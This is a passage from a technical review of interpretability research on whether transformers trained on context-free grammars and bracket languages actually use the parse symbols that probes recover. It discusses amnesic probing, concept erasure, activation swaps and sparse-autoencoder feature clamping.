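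Readable patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained other models only to copy bracket strings, and some developed attention heads that focused on closing brackets. This pattern looks syntactic but doesn't help with copying, which the models could do through the connections that carry each vector past the attention step.

These results concern single heads and weight matrices, so they weaken the attention evidence more than the probe evidence. All the good bracket models still have to distinguish prefixes that need different closing brackets. The variation fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth. They also say interpretable patterns can emerge, though perhaps not often. Allen-Zhu and Li's averages over many heads and strings are less likely to reflect chance patterns, but they come from one training run per model, so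 they can't show how much the solutions vary.

The bracket models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on strings of familiar lengths, where their accuracy was high. Wen and colleagues concluded from this that the models had not found the correct parsing algorithm.

### Replies from the parsing side

Supporters of the parsing interpretation can answer several of these points. Brackets are easy to parse because each closing bracket can be matched immediately, but in cfg3f, four of the nine pairs of terminals are complete right-hand sides, so a parser that accepted the first match would constantly go wrong. The grammar also generates far too many strings to memorise. A network that predicts cfg3f almost perfectly must somehow take competing readings into account, which rules out the simplest stack parser but not one that looks ahead or tracks several readings at once.

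Accurate probes can also be evidence of generalisation. Parley's models succeeded on strings whose tree shape was very rare in training, which is difficult to explain by memorisation. This is a milder test than Wen and colleagues' long bracket strings, though, because the shape did occur in training.

In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou and colleagues found a close match between trained models and a parsing design of their own. This match is better evidence of parsing than decodable labels alone, because a specific design leads to predictions that could fail. Distinguishing this design from its rivals would also require showing that the rivals match the models less well.

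Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "parsing" means. There is good evidence that next-token models parse in the sense of forming the right constituents and building larger ones from smaller ones, particularly since the smaller constituents become decodable first. The evidence is weak if parsing means filling in a table of all possible spans, and the probe for unused spans would be the most direct way to improve it. Under either definition, a parse that the network forms but doesn't use can't explain its predictions, and only interventions can show that the network uses it.

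## Testing whether the model uses the recovered symbols

A probe reads a hidden state without changing it, so its accuracy can't show whether the model's later layers use the symbol it recovers. To test this, researchers edit the hidden state and run the rest of the network. If the model uses the symbol, its predictions should change in the way the grammar requires.

### Why a readable symbol may be unused

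Hidden states contain a lot of information that has no effect on the output. A probe can read many ancestor symbols even from an untrained network, whose predictions are worthless. In a trained network, a probe may read a symbol that earlier layers used but later layers ignore. The symbol may also be stored twice, in which case the probe can read one copy while the later layers read the other.

Agarwal and colleagues found that pretrained language models with higher probe scores aren't reliably better at grammar. Their benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Structural-probe accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in the models' overall scores, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. On some of the hardest items, they also checked whether the probe had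 found the one link in the parse that should decide the answer, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's only 40 to 60% of the time. The study compared probe results with model behavior but didn't intervene on the models, so the models may still use parse information that the probes failed to extract.

### Removing a symbol

The simplest intervention is to delete the directions a probe uses and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor indicator of how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

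To tell A from B, a linear probe uses a single direction, the difference between its two rows of weights. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average hidden state, the edit is

h′ = h − (w · (h − μ)) w.

All edited states then have the same component along w, so the probe does no better than chance. (Many studies omit μ, which sets this component to zero.) A new probe may still find the symbol in other directions, so amnesic probing repeats the process until no linear probe does better than chance. Later methods, such as linear adversarial concept erasure (2022), search for a small set of directions that, when removed together, prevent any linear probe from recovering the symbol. Even then, the next feed-forward network may be able to recover it nonlinearly.

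In the toy grammar, we can calculate how much removing the symbol should raise the loss at position 4, where xyyx must end and yxyx must continue. The two strings are equally common as openings. A model that predicts correctly from the first constituent has a loss of 0 after xyyx and ln 2 after yxyx, an average of 0.35 nats. Without that information, the best prediction is 1/2 for the end marker and 1/4 each for x and y, with an average loss of 1.04 nats. The expected increase is therefore 0.69 nats, or one bit. The loss should not change at positions 2 and 3, where the correct predictions are the same for both strings. If it rises there too, the edit has damaged something else.

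The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions. This is a lenient test in a wide network, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional hidden state carries on average 1/768 of the variation between hidden states, and the probe's direction may carry far more. A stricter control would remove directions that carry as much variation as the probe's. Another would remove the directions that a probe uses to predict the shuffled labels of a control task, since those labels are irrelevant to the model's own task.

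### Swapping one symbol for another

Removal can show that a direction matters, but not that it stands for A or B. For that, researchers replace the part of a hidden state that encodes one symbol with the corresponding part from a second string:

h′ = h_recipient + P(h_donor − h_recipient),

where P keeps only the chosen directions. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, many kinds of swap fit this formula, from single neurons to whole layers. If P keeps every direction, the edit replaces the whole state.

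Suppose the recipient is xyyx and the donor is yxyx. If we change the first constituent's symbol from A to B wherever the model stores it, the predictions should be as follows:

| Symbols read | Unedited model | After changing A to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xy | x or y, 1/2 each | x or y, 1/2 each |
| xyy | x | x |
| xyyx | end | x or y, 1/2 each |

The difference appears only once the second constituent is complete, because that constituent is a B either way.

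The test is exact because a context-free grammar determines what would have to follow a B made of xy, even though no string in the language contains one. The positions also line up, since xy and yx have the same length. For three-symbol constituents, yyx pairs with xxy.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, requires a successful edit to produce the computation that goes with the new state, not merely make the model worse. After xyyx, a damaged model might give the end marker, x and y probability 1/3 each. The end marker's fall from 1 to 1/3 could then pass for a partly successful swap. The reverse swap is a better test. Replacing the first B with an A should make the model give the end marker probability 1 after yxyx, which random damage is unlikely to do.

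*Beyond the Training Horizon* also warns that swapping a whole state may transfer several properties at once. At position 2, the recipient has a y and the donor has an x. If later layers read only the terminals, the swap would make xyyx look like xxyx, a complete B ("xxy") followed by the start of another. The model would then predict x with certainty, instead of x or y with equal probability, so the output can be used to tell a changed symbol from a changed terminal.

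Larger grammars allow another control, in which the donor has the same symbol but different terminals. In one cfg3 grammar, the symbol 9 can produce 3 3 or 1 1. Swapping one for the other should not affect later predictions once it is clear that the constituent has ended.

### When a swap fails

The model may use the symbol even if a swap fails. At position 4 of xyyx, the model can attend to the original x and y and work out the A again. It may also have copied the A to later positions before the layer of the swap. The swap therefore has to cover every position that holds the symbol, and it may have to continue through the later layers.

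Swaps that cover more places succeed more easily, but their success is less informative. In the last layer of any good predictor, some direction at position 4 separates strings that end from strings that continue. Swapping along that direction is bound to change the prediction, which shows only that the output layer uses its input.

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, encountered the problem of repaired edits. Their three-layer transformers filled in masked tokens on square boards. Each board contained one or more objects, and each object was a fixed arrangement of nine tokens. The same token could belong to different objects, so a model had to infer the object from context, much as it must infer a nonterminal in cfg3.

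The test used two boards that differed only in their object, masked the same position on both, and swapped part of the hidden states there. The swap succeeded if the model filled the masked position with the other object's token. After the last attention step, swapping the 10 to 20 numbers (out of 64) that a probe weighted most heavily was enough, compared with about 40 chosen at random. Swapping along a single direction, instead of swapping individual numbers, was often enough too. The effect was only slightly weaker when the swapped-in values were averaged over many tokens of the second object, so it didn't come from transferring the identity of one particular token.

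A probe could identify the object almost perfectly after the first attention step, but swaps at a single position had much less effect in the earlier layers. Editing all of the object's tokens together made those early swaps considerably more effective. Ferry and colleagues concluded that the network "self-heals", using the unedited tokens to overwrite the edit. After the last attention step, where this repair is impossible, editing the other tokens made no difference. Just before the output, swaps became weaker again although the probe still worked, which suggests that the network was no longer using the object's label.

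In other experiments, four objects made up a larger composite object. Networks trained on boards with scattered gaps developed a clear representation of the composites only if they also had to reconstruct entire missing objects. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of why DeBERTa lacks the symbols near the root of cfg3f.

Ferry and colleagues also tested whether the network builds the composite from its parts. When they changed the object labels on the visible tokens but left the tokens' identities intact, a probe could no longer find the correct composite in the next layers. When they replaced each visible token's vector with the average for its object, which removed the token's identity, the composite was still readable, but not if the averages came from the wrong objects. The results held in four separately trained networks. They are the most direct evidence so far that a transformer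 combines smaller units into larger ones, though the objects had fixed shapes, so the network never had to locate the boundaries between constituents.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

The opposite error is also possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can produce the expected output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

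A small invented example shows how. Suppose that three numbers in the hidden state matter:

- a is +1 for A and −1 for B, but no later layer reads it.
- b is always 0.
- c is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the model ends the string if c + 3b is positive.

The model's score is c + 3b, but b is 0 on every real string, so the model normally decides using c. A probe that reads a + b is also perfectly accurate, because b never varies. If we replace an A state's component along the probe's direction with that of a B state, (a, b, c) changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The score falls from 1 to −2, so the model continues the string, as it should after a B. But c still has its value for A, so the output changed only because the swap gave b a value that no real string produces.

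Removing the direction would be just as misleading, because it turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the score again becomes negative. Researchers can detect the error by swapping along a and b separately, since neither swap has any effect. They can also check whether the edited states resemble real ones.

The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction because it strongly affects the output. Swapping the whole state avoids the problem at that position, because the model itself produced the inserted vector, but it also transfers everything else in the vector. Whole-state swaps and swaps along a few directions have different weaknesses, so the evidence is more convincing when both succeed. Makelov and colleagues still allow swaps along chosen directions, but ask for additional evidence that the model normally uses them.

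### Features without effects

Researchers can also look for directions without using labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a list of numbers, or features, most of which are zero, and reconstructs the hidden state from them. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained autoencoders on two-layer transformers for three grammars, which generated matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid.

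One feature in the arithmetic model was active when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string. This feature was then clamped, or held at a fixed value, while the model finished four strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model supplied exactly those numbers whether the feature was held at its negative extreme, zero or its positive extreme. Clamping an "adjective" feature in the English model also had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

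Parts of speech sit directly above the words in a grammar like this, so the English experiment comes close to intervening on nonterminals. But a model can usually identify a word's part of speech without parsing the sentence.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's training requiring that mixing the features of two tokens mix the model's outputs in the same proportions. The new features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the predicted effects. For instance, the adjective feature controlled how often the model produced nouns, the only words that can follow adjectives in this grammar. Stronger edits also made more sentences ungrammatical.

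Only the autoencoder had changed, so the transformer must already have been sensitive to these directions. The earlier null results therefore applied only to the features the first autoencoders had found, and couldn't show that the model didn't use parts of speech. But the new training term favours features that affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues' warning applies to these features. The method also found no such features for the counter or the brackets. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because both depend more on attention, while the new term favours directions that the feed-forward network reads.

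### Removal in bracket languages

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports a much stronger effect from removing a single direction. Singh trained a one-layer model on strings that interleave up to eight kinds of brackets, then fitted a probe for the number of open brackets of each kind. With six kinds, removing the probe's main direction reduced the share of strings the model handled without error from 100% to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

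However, Singh edited only the final hidden states, just before the output layer. That layer's prediction for each closing bracket depends on whether any bracket of that kind is open, so the final state of any accurate model must contain a direction that separates zero open brackets from one or more. Singh's result confirms that the output layer uses this direction, but doesn't show whether the network uses the count in earlier layers. He suggests editing the middle layers as a next step.

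In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and fitted probes for the nesting depth and for the distance between two brackets in the parse tree. They then removed the distance probe's directions from the 64-dimensional hidden states and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their openers.

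| Directions removed | Drop, probe's directions | Drop, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

*Drop in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1*

Removing the probe's directions did less harm than removing random ones. By contrast, on harder versions of the language, blocking attention to the matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random attention link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on looking up the opener, and that depth and distance are readable but largely unnecessary.

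The evidence for the lookup is convincing, but the null result for distance is weaker. The probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true distances, so its directions may have missed most of the model's information about distance. Sharma and colleagues also fitted the probes to the final layer's hidden states, and removing directions there would come too late to affect the lookup.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that the location of the edit matters. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights. Removing 8 to 32 directions reduced the attention weight on the correct opener by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions therefore seemed essential in this test, even though they had seemed useless in the other. However, Sharma and colleagues report no random-direction control for this test, and the table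 shows that removing eight random directions can badly damage such a small model.

Different training runs can also produce different mechanisms. One of their models did the lookup in its first layer instead of its second, so an experiment that edited only the second layer would have missed it.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in a pretrained language model with 14 billion parameters. The model had to find paths through small trees described in its prompt. Removing six directions that encoded depth and distance cut its accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which its hidden states varied most. But they had fitted their probes to only the ten most variable directions, so the two sets probably overlapped. The model clearly needed the depth and distance directions, but perhaps not because of the tree information in them.

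### The missing test on nonterminals

Nobody appears to have published such a swap for the nonterminals of a generated grammar like cfg3. Allen-Zhu and Li, Garnier-Brun and colleagues, and Parley probed their models but report no edits to the hidden states that encode nonterminals. The abstract of *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* doesn't mention any. It is therefore unknown whether these models use the nonterminals that probes find in them.

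Parley's models would be a good place to start. They make no prediction at position 9, where a probe can decode the first level-2 symbol, so that symbol can affect the output only through later positions. A researcher could swap in a different level-2 symbol at the middle layer and see whether the prediction for the string's last symbol changes.

The inside-outside algorithm can compute the correct probabilities for the last symbol after a swap by treating positions 1 to 9 as a constituent with the donor's symbol. The pairs of strings need careful selection. The top layer of rules affects the loss so little that many swaps would barely change the correct prediction, and many others would have no correct prediction because only a quarter of all triples of level-2 symbols are grammatical. If well-chosen swaps still failed, the next step would be to edit all nine positions, which would stop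 the later layers from rebuilding the original symbol.

In cfg3f, a swap near the root should have a visible effect sooner than in the toy grammar. After an initial 20, the next level-2 constituent is equally likely to be a 19, a 20 or a 21, but after a 21 it must be a 19. The first few terminals may not be enough to tell which symbol came next, so the edited model could generate the whole constituent and a parser could identify it. Changing a 20 to a 21 should raise the share of 19s from a third to 100%, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. The swap should start at the end of the first constituent, where the local probes found the symbol.
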